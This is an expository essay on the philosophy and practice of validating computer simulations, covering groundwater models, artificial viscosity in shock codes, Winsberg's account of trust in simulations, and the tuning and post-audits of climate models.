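Some of the disagreement comes from the word "model". Oreskes and colleagues allow that "valid" might suit a general-purpose computer code with no known flaws, but not its results for a particular site. In 1996 Jens Christian Refsgaard and Jesper Knudsen argued that a modeller can validate a model of a particular site but never a general modelling system. These positions can both be right, because Oreskes and colleagues took "valid" to mean free of detectable flaws, while Refsgaard and Knudsen took validation to mean showing that a model predicts accurately outside the calibration period. Nordstrom (2012), in *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry*, blames the heavy use of computer codes for blurring the difference between a code and a model.

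### Trust that grows with hard tests

Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007), in *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation*, regard the impossibility claim as "hardly news". Statisticians have long taught that a test can fail to reject a hypothesis but cannot prove it. They propose to measure how much trust a model has earned. After each test, they multiply the previous level of trust by a factor F, which depends on how well the model did and how new the test was. One of their formulas is

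F = [tanh(p/q + 1/c) / tanh(1 + 1/c)]⁴.

Here p is a grade for the model's fit to the data, q is a reference grade for all the other possible explanations, and c is the novelty of the test. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, which limits how much trust a model can gain from one test. With the values that they suggest for p/q and c, the factors are:

| Novelty of the test | Poor fit (p/q = 0.1) | Good fit (p/q = 10) |
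|---|---|---|
| Marginally useful (c = 1) | 0.48 | 1.16 |
| Substantially new (c = 10) | 0.004 | 2.4 |
| Important (c = 100) | 0.0004 | 2.9 |

Passing an important new test nearly triples the trust in a model, while failing one cuts it by a factor of about 2,400. A model would then have to pass eight equally important tests to regain the lost trust, and few models ever undergo that many.

The scheme is a sensible guide when applied to the aquifer. A match at one more well would raise trust in the model by at most 16%, while dating the water could nearly triple that trust or eliminate it. The scheme also allows for differences in the strength of evidence, which are left out when validation is simply called impossible.

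The formula's weak point is c, the novelty of a test. Sornette and colleagues admit that experts must judge this, that they will disagree, and that judging well requires already having some understanding of the system. The formula shows that extra wells in the aquifer are redundant, but at Yucca Mountain, an expert who was sure that water stayed out of the fractures might have seen little point in looking for recent water deep in the rock. The formula can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

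Sornette and colleagues also see a fundamental problem in judging tests that do not overlap with the intended use, as when Crater was used to assess the foam strike on Columbia. They treat the choice to rely on a model as a decision about risk, as the FDA's guidance does.

### Any empirical claim, and a ten-thousand-year forecast

Several steps of the 1994 argument apply to all empirical knowledge. The problems of auxiliary hypotheses and affirming the consequent affect a prediction about a cup of coffee as much as one about a repository. Oreskes and colleagues themselves conclude that nobody can ever verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind. These steps are correct, but they give no reason to trust a groundwater model less than the calculations behind a bridge. They count only against claims of certainty, which some of the agencies came close to making in their definitions.

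The other steps matter much more for some models than for others. A water company that predicts next year's well levels can measure those levels within a year and correct the model. Modellers of a nuclear waste repository have to infer the release of radioactive material from measurements of other things, and a single fracture that carries water quickly could change the answer if the boreholes missed it. They must also make assumptions about the future climate, and they will never see the result. Incomplete inputs, nonuniqueness and change are therefore serious practical objections to a long forecast of an open system, even if a rough answer is enough.

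However, a decision does not always need an accurate forecast. Suppose that the contaminant in the aquifer loses half its radioactivity every five years and that the regulator allows 1% of it to reach the river. After 35 years, 0.8% is left, and after 69 years less than 0.01%. Both models meet the limit, so the decision does not depend on which is right. The National Research Council's *Conceptual Models of Flow and Transport in the Fractured Vadose Zone* (2001) similarly treats the adequacy of testing as dependent on the problem that a model has to address.

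Modellers can apply the same reasoning to real sites by keeping every model that fits the data acceptably and reporting the range of their predictions, as the hydrologist Keith Beven has long recommended. Neuman and Wierenga (2003) developed a strategy for the US nuclear regulator that accounts for uncertainty at every stage of modelling, including the choice of conceptual model. The range reflects only the possibilities included in the models, so if water flows through fractures and every model leaves this out, even the fastest flow they predict will be too slow.

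## Shock waves, artificial viscosity and trust built piece by piece

A groundwater model can be wrong because the modeller overlooked something, such as water running through fractures. The inventors of shock wave simulations, by contrast, deliberately added a term they knew to be false, called artificial viscosity, and it improved the results. Philosophers of science have used cases like this to ask why anyone should trust a simulation when nobody believes all its equations.

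### Spreading a shock over a few cells

A shock wave is a moving front, such as the edge of a blast, across which the pressure, density and velocity of a gas jump. The front is only a few mean free paths thick. A mean free path is the average distance a molecule travels between collisions, which in ordinary air is less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. Filling a cubic metre with grid cells one mean free path wide would take about 3 × 10²¹ cells, while the finest grid in the FDA's pump study had 76.5 million.

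On any practical grid, the jump at a shock front happens between one cell and the next. Standard numerical formulas assume that quantities change smoothly, and the first shock simulations at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory produced false ripples behind the front. Staff removed the ripples by tracking the front, which required constant attention from a person at the computer. *Artificial Viscosity* (Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning, 2022) traces a better idea to a March 1944 letter in which the physicist Rudolf Peierls suggested that the mathematician John von Neumann assume a viscosity much larger than the real one. Robert Richtmyer worked out the details in two reports in 1948, and he and von Neumann published the method in 1950. *On the origins of Lagrangian hydrodynamic methods* (Morgan and Archer, 2021) counts Richtmyer's method as the last of four distinct ones from Los Alamos in those years.

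In modern notation, the program adds an extra amount q to the pressure in each cell:

q = c × ρ × Δx² × (du/dx)²

Here ρ is the density of the gas, Δx the width of the cell, u the velocity, and c a number the user chooses, usually about 2. Where the gas flows smoothly, the velocity barely changes from one cell to the next, so q is close to zero. Inside the shock, q is large and turns kinetic energy into heat, as real viscosity does.

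Real viscous forces are proportional to du/dx. Richtmyer used its square so that strong and weak shocks would have about the same width in cells. If the velocity changes by Δu across n cells, du/dx is about Δu/(nΔx), and the cell width cancels out of q, leaving about cρ(Δu)²/n². The pressure jump across a strong shock is also proportional to ρ(Δu)², so q can match it only if n is about the same for every strong shock and every grid. In practice, the front covers three or four cells. With cells one centimetre wide, the simulated front is roughly a hundred thousand times too thick.

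### Why the speed and the jump come out right

Suppose a very cold gas with a density of 1 flows at a speed of 1 into a solid wall (in any consistent units). The gas stops at the wall, and a shock moves back through the incoming gas at an unknown speed s. Conservation laws are enough to find s:

- Mass: the shock meets the gas at a speed of 1 + s, so it sweeps up 1 + s units of mass in each unit of time. Meanwhile, the layer of stopped gas grows by s, so its density is (1 + s)/s.
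- Momentum: each unit of mass arrives with one unit of momentum and loses it. The pressure behind the shock supplies the force, so that pressure must be 1 + s.
- Energy: each unit of mass arrives with a kinetic energy of ½, all of which becomes heat.

In a gas of single atoms, such as helium, the pressure is ⅔ × density × heat energy per unit of mass. Here that is ⅔ × (1 + s)/s × ½, or (1 + s)/(3s), which equals 1 + s only if s = ⅓. The density behind the shock is then 4 and the pressure is 4/3.

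Viscosity does not appear in this calculation because it acts only inside the front. The gas on either side moves at a uniform speed, so q is zero there. A larger viscosity makes the density rise from 1 to 4 more gradually but does not change the final value. Physicists had known since 1870 that the speed of a shock and the jump across it do not depend on the real viscosity, so they had good reason to expect that an artificial viscosity would not change them either.

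The argument works only if the front keeps a steady shape. In 1987 William Noh, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, described how the shape changes on an uneven grid. Since q depends on the cell width, the front gets thicker as it moves from small cells into large ones, and the jump comes out wrong. Noh also studied wall heating, in which the gas next to a wall becomes too hot when a shock reflects from it. He devised a test problem to expose this error, and the example above is a simple version of it. A user can therefore trust a simulation for the speed of a shock but not for the temperature beside the wall.

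Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning argue that the added term has some physical basis. A similar term appears when physicists write equations for averages over small volumes instead of for single points, and these averages are what a grid stores. They also point out that real shocks are about twice as thick as the standard equations of viscous flow predict, so a grid fine enough to resolve the front would still give the wrong thickness. If they are right, the method's success is less surprising. But c is still not a measurable property of the gas, and users often choose it by trial and error.

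### How a simulation earns trust

The philosopher Eric Winsberg has built a general account of trust in simulations from cases like this. In *Sanctioning Models*, Winsberg (1999) argues that scientists need a complex chain of inferences to get from a theory to knowledge of a particular system. He writes that philosophers had mostly ignored this chain because they studied how scientists justify theories, not how they apply them.

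In 2001 he gave the example of simulating convection in a red giant, a swollen old star in which hot gas rises and cooler gas sinks. Physicists do not seriously doubt the basic laws governing the gas. But they cannot solve the equations exactly for a whole star, so they must simplify them, and nobody can measure the flow deep inside it to check the result.

Winsberg describes the knowledge that such simulations provide as "downward, motley, and autonomous", terms he explains in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Computer Simulations in Science*. It is downward because scientists start from an accepted theory and work towards a particular case. It is motley because they also depend on approximations, numerical tricks, outright fictions and a lot of trial and error. It is autonomous because data are too sparse for comparison with observations to justify the results on its own.

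In Winsberg's account, scientists justify, or "sanction", a simulation's results by combining many checks. A modeller of a red giant could run the program on simpler flows with known solutions, compare the star's simulated brightness with telescope observations, and add heat at the centre to see whether the gas responds as a physicist would expect. Each check covers only part of what the program does, and he thinks confidence comes from their agreement.

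Winsberg also argues that modelling techniques gain credibility over years of use, as the philosopher Ian Hacking had argued of laboratory instruments and procedures. Artificial viscosity is an example. Richtmyer supported it in 1948 with a physical argument and fewer than 20 steps of calculation, apparently done by hand, and the 1950 paper showed no simulations at all. Users today can draw on more than seventy years of experience, including the discovery of wall heating. A technique with well-known faults can deserve more trust than a new one with no known faults, because users know when to avoid the older technique.

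Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss objected in 2009 that simulation raises no new philosophical problem. Scientists also use approximations and fictions in models they solve with pencil and paper. With a simulation, they must ask whether the computer's solution is close enough to the exact one, which is a question for mathematicians, and whether the model represents the real system, which is a question about any model. Winsberg replied that simulation is new because it combines all three features. For engineers, the more important disagreement is whether anyone can answer the two questions separately.

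### Can verification and validation be separated?

Engineers aim to verify a simulation before they validate it, so that a numerical error can't hide an error in the physics. Winsberg claims that they can't do this in practice for complex, nonlinear models. Jebeile and Ardourel set out his reasoning in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*. The mathematical arguments that a program has solved its equations accurately are usually weak, so modellers try to show that the equations and the numerical method together give reliable results, partly by comparing the output with real data. If the output doesn't match, either the equations or the method could be at fault. If it does match, two errors may have cancelled, as in the coffee example, where large time steps made up for the missing evaporation. Winsberg concludes that "simulation results are sanctioned all at once".

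He adds that modellers sometimes choose equations to suit the numerical method, which makes it hard to say where the model ends and the method begins. Artificial viscosity is an example. If q belongs to the equations, as Noh held, then a program with no numerical error will still overheat the gas at the wall, and the fault is in the model. If q belongs to the numerical method, the same overheating is a numerical error. The distinction has limited practical importance, because Noh's test problem compares the program with the exact solution for a gas without artificial viscosity and so reveals the overheating either way.

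Margaret Morrison replied in 2015 that Winsberg exaggerates. She accepts that verification is fallible and not completely independent of validation. But she argues that engineers have well-developed techniques, such as manufactured solutions, for particular kinds of error and apply them in a deliberate order. Past mistakes do not show that numerical methods are unsound, since many came from human error or from theories that later proved wrong. She concedes that discretization error is particularly hard to estimate.

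Jebeile and Ardourel strengthen her case with a theorem by the mathematician Peter Lax. A numerical scheme is *consistent* if the error it makes in a single step vanishes as the steps get smaller, and *stable* if its results stay within bounds. For linear equations, mathematicians can prove without any data that a scheme with both properties converges to the exact solution. This is a counterexample to the claim that mathematical arguments are always weak. However, the equations for shocks, stars and climate are nonlinear, so the theorem doesn't cover the cases Winsberg had in mind.

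*Formal methods* use logic to prove that a program has a stated property for every possible input. One tool, Astrée, proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of code, could never cause a run-time error such as a division by zero. John Baugh and Alper Altuntas applied another tool, Alloy, to ADCIRC, a model that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses to predict flooding from hurricanes. ADCIRC divides the coast and sea floor into triangles. Alloy checked every possible case up to a size set by the user and found none in which two parts of the grid were connected only by a single corner point. It also checked the rule for when a dry triangle becomes wet.

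Jebeile and Ardourel conclude that Winsberg and Morrison are each right about different fields. In their view, engineers can separate verification from validation where safety or security requires it, as in aerospace and defence, while climate scientists often cannot. They cite a survey of 283 people who work with simulations, in which 21.2% said they verified models formally and 35.8% said they relied on systematic trial and error. They expect this separation to become more common as formal methods spread.

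Kadowaki (2022), in *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation*, objects that these examples do not show what Jebeile and Ardourel need. A program can solve its equations inaccurately on a well-formed grid. Astrée's proof has the same limitation. With a plus sign in place of the minus, the coffee program would never divide by zero, but it would still heat the coffee to 210 °C. Formal methods can usefully rule out some programming mistakes, but in these examples they did not measure discretization error, the part that Morrison admits is difficult.

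Kadowaki also doubts that manufactured solutions can fill the gap for simulations of galaxies. Galaxies contain shocks and other abrupt jumps, and the version of the method that allows jumps needs a grid that follows each one exactly, which is impractical when turbulent gases mix. Testers can still run problems with known solutions, but these are much simpler than a galaxy and may not represent one. This argument does not prove that separation is impossible, and Kadowaki accepts that a better method could overturn it.

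### A flaw in a whole family of codes

Kadowaki also rejects the view that modellers of galaxies ought to fully separate verification from validation, and that nobody should trust their results if they can't. The evidence comes from the published tests of six astrophysics codes released between 2000 and 2015. Later codes generally came with more tests of gas flow than earlier ones. The earlier codes were therefore released too soon by the standard of engineers who want verification finished before validation begins.

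None of the surveyed codes released before 2008 came with a published test designed for the instabilities that mix gases, although physicists had a standard theory of them by 1961. When gases of different densities slide past each other, their boundary curls into spirals, and when a light gas pushes against a heavy one, fingers of gas form between them. These instabilities help determine how much gas a galaxy loses as it moves through its surroundings.

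In 2007 Oscar Agertz and colleagues published a comparison of codes on what is now called the "blob" test, in which a dense ball of gas sits in a supersonic wind. Instabilities should gradually tear the ball apart. Codes that divide space into a grid generally reproduced this, but those using the traditional form of *smoothed particle hydrodynamics*, which represents gas as moving particles, suppressed the mixing of the ball with the wind.

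Researchers traced the problem partly to an error that acted like surface tension at the boundary between dense and thin gas, holding the ball together. Some corrected it by adding an artificial conduction of heat, which, like artificial viscosity, is deliberately unphysical. Others changed how the codes calculate pressure or had each particle interact with more of its neighbours. Researchers also criticised the blob test and designed better ones, and developers of later codes of both types routinely include tests of mixing.

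Kadowaki is optimistic because astrophysicists used their knowledge of physics to recognise a numerical error, and the new tests taught them about both the codes and the gas. On this view, the risk that errors cancel unnoticed is no worse than the ordinary risk that a scientific theory fits the data for the wrong reason, and scientists deal with both as they keep inventing harder tests.

Specialists had known since the 1990s that particle codes had trouble with mixing, yet the codes were widely used for years before the test became standard. People who relied on them in 2005 to study how galaxies lose gas had weaker evidence than they may have thought. Present codes may have similar gaps. Kadowaki replies that users should trust each code only for the phenomena it has been tested on. This seems right, but it means giving up some results that the codes can produce.

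### When partial checks add up

Passing several checks is strong evidence if a bad simulation would probably have failed at least one of them. The philosopher Wendy Parker makes a similar point with the idea of a *severe test*, which a simulation would be unlikely to pass if the claim in question were false. She complains that modellers often put simulated and observed results side by side without explaining what the resemblance shows.

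Suppose half of all simulations of some kind have a serious flaw. Sound simulations pass every check, and each check misses a flaw 30% of the time. If the checks fail independently, a flawed simulation passes five of them only about 0.24% of the time, so one that passes all five is almost certainly sound. But suppose that in a tenth of the flawed simulations, the flaw lies in an assumption that all five checks share, so none can detect it. A simulation that passes all five then has about a 9.3% chance of being flawed. Adding five more checks that share the assumption reduces this only to 9.1%, while adding a single check that doesn't share it, and also misses flaws 30% of the time, reduces it to 3%.

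Kimoto and Chernoff, in *Convergence Properties of Finite-Difference Hydrodynamics Schemes in the Presence of Shocks*, found a real example in a scheme that uses artificial viscosity. Like many astrophysical programs, theirs tracked the heat energy of the gas instead of its total energy. They simulated a smooth wave that steepens into a shock. The program showed no sign of instability, and its errors shrank as expected before the shock formed. Afterward, the differences between runs on successively finer grids still shrank at the expected rate. Most users would have taken this as proof that the answer was accurate.

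The program was converging to a wrong answer. No energy could enter or leave the simulated region, so the total should have stayed constant, but after the shock formed, the error in the total levelled off at about 0.4% of the wave's initial energy, however fine the grid. In another test, the speed of the shock approached a value about 0.2% too low. The program was stable, behaved well in smooth flow and converged at the right rate, but none of these properties shows that the limit is correct when there is a shock. The energy check could reveal the problem because the correct total was known from the start. A version of the program that conserved total energy converged to the right solution.

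An error of 0.2% may not matter to someone who studies galaxies, but the example shows why the number of checks is a poor guide to how far a code can be trusted. Before 2007, agreement between two traditional particle codes would have been little evidence that they handled mixing correctly, since both suppressed it. Agreement between a particle code and a grid code would have been stronger evidence. Pronskikh, in *Computer modeling and simulation*, likewise recommends comparing programs that represent a system in ways as different as possible. His example is MAD and Synergia, two particle accelerator programs built on completely different high-level concepts. Both use the same equations of electromagnetism, so their agreement is no evidence for those equations, but physicists have plenty of other evidence for them.

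Pronskikh also proposes separating verification from validation. Specialists would verify the model of each elementary process, such as a particle hitting a nucleus, against theory. Others would then combine these models into a simulation of a whole accelerator and validate it against measurements. This division makes it easier to locate a fault when the parts have been tested thoroughly. It helps less when the fault arises from how the parts interact, or when a part works well only in the conditions its makers tried.

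### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

On Winsberg's account, scientists should weigh many separate reasons for trusting a result. No one person can follow every step of a large simulation, a problem the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls *epistemic opacity*. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that this need not prevent trust. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, adapts an older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They argue that, just as people can know what they see without understanding how their eyes work, scientists can be justified in believing the results of a reliable simulation even if nobody can trace how it reached them.

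Durán and Formanek still want evidence that the process is reliable, and they name four sources of it: verification and validation, checks that different models give similar results, past successes and failures, and expert judgement. The list is close to Winsberg's, but they differ from him on what the evidence has to establish. For Durán and Formanek, it supports the claim that the process is mostly right, and users may then accept a new result without a separate argument for it.

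Claus Beisbart suggests that scientists may treat simulations much as people treat their senses or the word of others, trusting them on the assumption that everything is working smoothly. Symons and Alvarado object that simulations haven't earned that kind of trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think philosophers must explain how a scientist who trusts an opaque simulation differs from someone who believes in a mechanical oracle. Durán and Formanek can answer that their scientist has a record of tests to point to, which the believer may not have.

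A harder problem for them is deciding which process the record describes. In 2005, a traditional particle code had a good record if the process was "simulating the gas in galaxies" and a bad one if it was "simulating the mixing of gases of different densities". A user who looked only at the broader record would have trusted the code on mixing, where it was wrong. To choose the right record, the user needs to know which features of a new case could make the code fail, which requires some understanding of how it works, though not of every step.

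## Climate models: tuning, entangled parts and fitness for a purpose

A global climate model simulates the air, oceans, ice and land together, often for a century or more. *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (Yale Climate Connections, 2025) reports that such models have more than a million lines of code and that no scientist fully understands all of one. Users can't wait until 2100 to check a projection, so they have to judge a model by its parts, its fit to the known climate and the track record of older models.

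### Exact laws and approximate clouds

The *dynamical core*, the part of a climate model with the firmest basis, solves the equations of fluid motion for the air and oceans on a grid. The grid points are typically 25 to 300 km apart, according to *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017). Most clouds are far smaller than that, but they strongly affect how much sunlight reaches the ground. Modellers therefore use a *parameterization*, a simplified formula that estimates the combined effect of processes smaller than a grid cell.

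Suppose a formula gives a cell no cloud when its average humidity is 80% or less and complete cloud cover at 100%, with a straight line in between. At 90% humidity, half the cell is cloudy. Nobody can derive the 80% threshold from the laws of physics, because cells with the same average humidity can contain different amounts of cloud. If a modeller lowers the threshold to 75%, the cell at 90% humidity becomes 60% cloudy. Real formulas are more elaborate. Some treat all the cumulus clouds in a cell as one rising plume of warm, moist air, and others treat them as a collection of plumes.

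Parameterizations make it harder to test a model by refining its grid. As the cells shrink, the model begins to resolve larger clouds directly and the parameterization has less to represent, so a change in the result may not come from discretization error. Easterbrook (2010), in *Verification and Validation of Earth System Models*, describes one way around this: testers replace the parameterizations with much simpler physics and check whether the dynamical core converges.

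### The simulation that became unstable

In 1956 the American meteorologist Norman Phillips published a simulation of the atmosphere's large-scale circulation, an ancestor of today's climate models. It produced realistic winds and storms, but after about a month of simulated time, errors grew until the flow no longer made sense.

Phillips later explained why. The equations multiply one pattern of motion by another, which creates shorter waves. If a wave three cells long is multiplied by itself, the result includes a wave one and a half cells long. A grid can't represent a wave shorter than two cells, and at the grid points this one has the same values as a wave three cells long. The program therefore adds it to the original wave, which can then grow as the process repeats. Shorter time steps don't prevent this, because the grid spacing causes it.

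Modellers could suppress the growth with extra viscosity, but that also weakened real motions. In 1966 Akio Arakawa published a better formula for how the wind carries *vorticity*, the local spin of the air. In two-dimensional flow without friction, the exact equations keep the total kinetic energy and the total squared vorticity constant. Ordinary formulas let these totals drift on a grid, while Arakawa's keeps them constant, apart from small errors due to the time step. For example, if the squared vorticities of all the cells add up to 10,000, no cell can have a vorticity above 100, so runaway growth is impossible.

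A stable simulation can still be wrong, for instance by putting a storm in the wrong place. Arakawa took the quantities that his scheme conserves from the exact equations, so a tester can check the scheme mathematically without weather data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the scheme as a case in which modellers choose equations partly to cancel numerical errors, which would blur the line between verification and validation, but that description fits artificial viscosity better.

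### Tuning to the planet's energy balance

Modellers tune the values in the cloud formulas because they can't derive the right ones mathematically. They may first adjust a formula on its own in a single column of air, then the model of the whole atmosphere or ocean, and finally the complete model.

Modellers tune climate models mainly to match the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses. Sunlight delivers about 340 watts per square metre (W/m²), averaged over the globe, and the planet currently retains only about 0.5 W/m². If a model's balance is off by 1 W/m², its average surface temperature typically shifts by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds cool the Earth by about 20 W/m², with an uncertainty of several W/m². A 5% error in this cooling could therefore change the model's temperature by about as much as the Earth has warmed since the start of the industrial era.

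Modellers adjust parameters such as the speed at which ice crystals fall. Faster crystals leave less ice cloud, so the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat to space. Modellers change the speed until the two flows nearly balance.

Hourdin and colleagues report a 2014 poll in which 22 of 23 modelling centres said they adjusted parameters to get desired properties, such as the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. This balance was a decisive target for 70% of the centres, and 65% frequently adjusted the formulas for cloud droplets and ice crystals. The respondents were attending a meeting on tuning, so they may not have been typical.

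They disagreed about whether to tune a model to twentieth-century warming. Matching it was very important or decisive to 35%, while 30% would not consider it at all during development. Some saw the temperature record as a useful constraint, and others wanted to save it for an independent test.

### How two models can match the same warming

Hourdin and colleagues give a simple approximation that shows why this disagreement matters:

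warming = F / (κ + α)

Here F is the *forcing*, the change in the energy balance caused by greenhouse gases, air pollution and other influences. Each degree of warming sends κ watts per square metre into the deep ocean and an extra α out to space. A small α means a high *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, so they offset some of the forcing from greenhouse gases.

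Two hypothetical models have values of κ and α within the range that Hourdin and colleagues report. In both, κ is 0.8 and greenhouse gases have added 2.7 W/m² so far.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra heat lost to space per degree (α) | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Aerosol forcing so far (W/m²) | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Warming so far (°C) | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Warming with 5 W/m² from greenhouse gases and no aerosols (°C) | 2.5 | 3.3 |
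| Climate sensitivity (°C) | 3.1 | 5.3 |

Like the two aquifers with identical water levels, these models match the same data for different reasons, so past warming can't distinguish them. Natural variability alone can change a century's warming by about 0.1 °C, so even a perfect model need not match the record more closely than that. But if people burn more fuel and clean up the air, model B warms 0.8 °C more than model A.

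In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found that climate models with high sensitivity tended to have a smaller total forcing. This may be because some modellers tuned their models towards the observed warming, deliberately or not, but other explanations are possible. The pattern was less clear in the next generation of models.

A test with the climate model GFDL CM3 showed how such tuning could work. The model warmed too little over the twentieth century because aerosols cooled it strongly through their effect on clouds. Its developers could get a more realistic warming by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size, but that size was smaller than observations support. They ran this test after they finalized the published version, so it was not an attempt to improve the published result.

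Users often can't tell how much tuning went into a model's match with observations. The fifth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which centres around the world run the same experiments, did not require them to document their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suspect that many modellers saw tuning as tinkering or feared that disclosing it would help people who dispute climate projections. *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six US modeling centers* (Schmidt, Bader and colleagues, 2017) reports a growing recognition that the process needs to be more transparent.

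### Using the same data twice

In 2013 the philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl disputed the rule that a model must be validated with data that were not used to tune it. They argued that, in Bayesian terms, tuning tests hypotheses, because the data support some parameter values more than others and can also support one model more than another.

Suppose that two models each have ten equally plausible settings for a cloud parameter, and that one setting of the first model and five of the second give the right energy balance. Both models can be tuned to match the data. But a setting chosen at random would match 10% of the time in the first model and 50% in the second, so the data favour the second by five to one. The tuning data therefore provide evidence about the models, though a reader can't see this from the final settings alone.

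Mathias Frisch replied in 2015 that a successful prediction can still confirm a model more than an equally good match produced by tuning. This is plausible for climate models because modellers have many parameters to adjust and can make one error cancel another. If nearly every model can be tuned to the right energy balance, getting that balance right doesn't help identify the good models. Both sides have reason to want modellers to publish the settings that failed.

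Keeping data out of the tuning doesn't solve the problem completely. Modellers already know how much the world has warmed, and they may stop adjusting a sensitive parameter once the model matches that warming. Warming that happens after a model is published is a better test because nobody could have tuned the model to it.

### Tracing an error to its source

If errors can cancel, modellers will want to know which part of a model caused each success or failure. In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue that identifying that part is extremely difficult or even impossible. They call the problem *confirmation holism*, meaning that evidence bears on the whole model rather than its separate parts.

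They give three reasons. First, the parts interact throughout a run, so the simulated climate is not a sum of separate results. Second, programmers add *kludges*, inelegant fixes that make the current version work but may not suit another. Third, later parts come to depend on earlier ones, including the kludges, which makes the earlier parts hard to replace. In a later paper, *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity*, Lenhard (2018) argues that parameterization and tuning also erode the separation between parts and are to some extent unavoidable.

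In an invented example, a model has a sensitivity of 3.0 °C. A new cloud formula raises it to 3.5, a new aerosol formula raises it to 3.2, and the two together raise it to 5.0. The cloud formula adds 0.5 degrees if the modeller installs it first and 1.8 if it is second, so its share of the increase has no single correct value. The four runs still show that most of the increase requires both formulas, which is what a modeller needs to know to fix the model. However, 30 such changes would have more than a billion combinations, and Easterbrook notes that a single run of a complete model can take weeks.

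*Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O’Loughlin, 2023) raises two objections to Lenhard and Winsberg. They admit that scientists have traced some errors, and they leave unclear what would count as success, since a critic could always ask whether a faulty cloud formula was responsible for all of an error or only half. Scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran one model nearly 300 times to find out why new emissions data had made its surface too warm. They traced the problem mainly to the formation of clouds, which depends on aerosols.

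Researchers can also diagnose an error that several models share. In 1995 Peter Gleckler and colleagues examined 15 atmosphere models, some of which implied the wrong direction for the flow of heat in parts of the southern oceans. They suspected that the simulated clouds were the cause. When they replaced each model's cloud effects with observed values and recalculated the flow, its direction was correct. The result supports their diagnosis but does not show which part of any cloud formula was wrong.

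O'Loughlin offers another explanation for the failures that Lenhard and Winsberg cite from comparisons of many models. One comparison involved 31 groups, whose models differed in many ways at once, and knowledge of how each model worked was scattered among the people who had built it. An outsider would therefore have struggled to explain why two models disagreed, even if every group had understood its own model perfectly.

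Modellers also test parts separately before combining them. Easterbrook describes programs that simulate a single column of the atmosphere, and automatic checks that water, carbon and energy do not appear or vanish. In another test, the model runs an old and a new formula at every step but uses only the old one's results, so testers can compare the two under the same conditions. These methods weaken the claim that diagnosis is impossible, but a formula that works in a single column can still fail once it interacts with the surrounding winds.

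Compensating errors also make a model harder to improve. If an old cloud formula made clouds too bright and modellers compensated by tuning the sea ice to be too dark, a better cloud formula will at first make the model's temperature less accurate. Someone who judged the new formula only by the model's overall fit would reject it.

### Adequate for which purpose?

Wendy Parker argues that evidence can't confirm a climate model as a whole, because its makers already know that some of its assumptions are false. In 2009 she proposed that scientists instead test whether a model is *adequate for a purpose*, such as projecting the average global temperature thirty years ahead to within 0.3 °C. Her proposal resembles the engineers' idea of validation for an intended use. It also makes the 1994 argument about truth in open systems less important, because a model can be adequate even if some of its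 assumptions are false.

Adequacy also depends on who will use the model and how. A detailed model that takes weeks to run is inadequate, however accurate it is, for someone who needs to compare a thousand emissions policies within a week. A simple energy-balance model might be adequate for that comparison but useless to a city planning for heavier rain. Hourdin and colleagues describe models that consistently produce too little monsoon rain, and tuning often fails to remove errors like this. Such a model might still be adequate for global temperature.

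Parker's view requires an argument that connects each test to the purpose. A tuned match to today's average temperature reveals little about how a model responds to more carbon dioxide. A match to the cooling after a volcanic eruption is more relevant because it tests the response to a change in forcing, but an eruption's effect lasts only a few years. Nobody can test a projection for 2100 directly, so modellers can still disagree about whether a model is adequate for that purpose.

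### Seventeen old projections

Some climate projections are now old enough for a post-audit. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. It counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 17 met this test, while four projected too much warming and three too little.

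A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to forcing or because the modellers assumed the wrong forcing. To separate these causes, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming by the increase in forcing. For example, suppose a model projected 0.9 °C of warming from an increase of 1.8 W/m², and the world warmed by 0.6 °C after an increase of 1.2 W/m². The projected warming was 50% too high, but the response was 0.5 °C per W/m² in both cases. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

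The best-known example is the projection James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. Its middle scenario overestimated the subsequent warming by about 54%, and its forcing grew 27% faster than the actual forcing. Correcting for the difference in forcing (1.54 divided by 1.27) leaves a response about 21% too strong. The projection passes the test corrected for forcing because the uncertainty is large enough to include an error of that size.

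The correction added five projections to those that passed and removed one, J. Murray Mitchell's from 1970, which had matched the observed warming but responded too strongly to forcing. Like several others from the 1970s, it assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once, with no delay from the ocean, which made its warming too fast. These projections also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too weak and partly offset the first error.

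Another failure may reflect a flaw in the corrected test itself. Hansen's lowest scenario kept forcing roughly constant after 2000. The simulated world could still go on warming, because the ocean would have been catching up with earlier forcing. Dividing that warming by a very small increase in forcing exaggerates the response.

This record is better than that of the five groundwater models, all of which failed their post-audits. A global average smooths out local variations that a groundwater model has to get right. Human influences on the climate also kept pushing in the same direction, while new pumping or irrigation often surprised the groundwater modellers.

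The 17 projections are not all independent, because three are scenarios from Hansen's 1988 paper and two come from his 1981 paper. Some were also tested over short periods, which makes their scores uncertain. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no change, the corrected score for the 2001 projection could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98.

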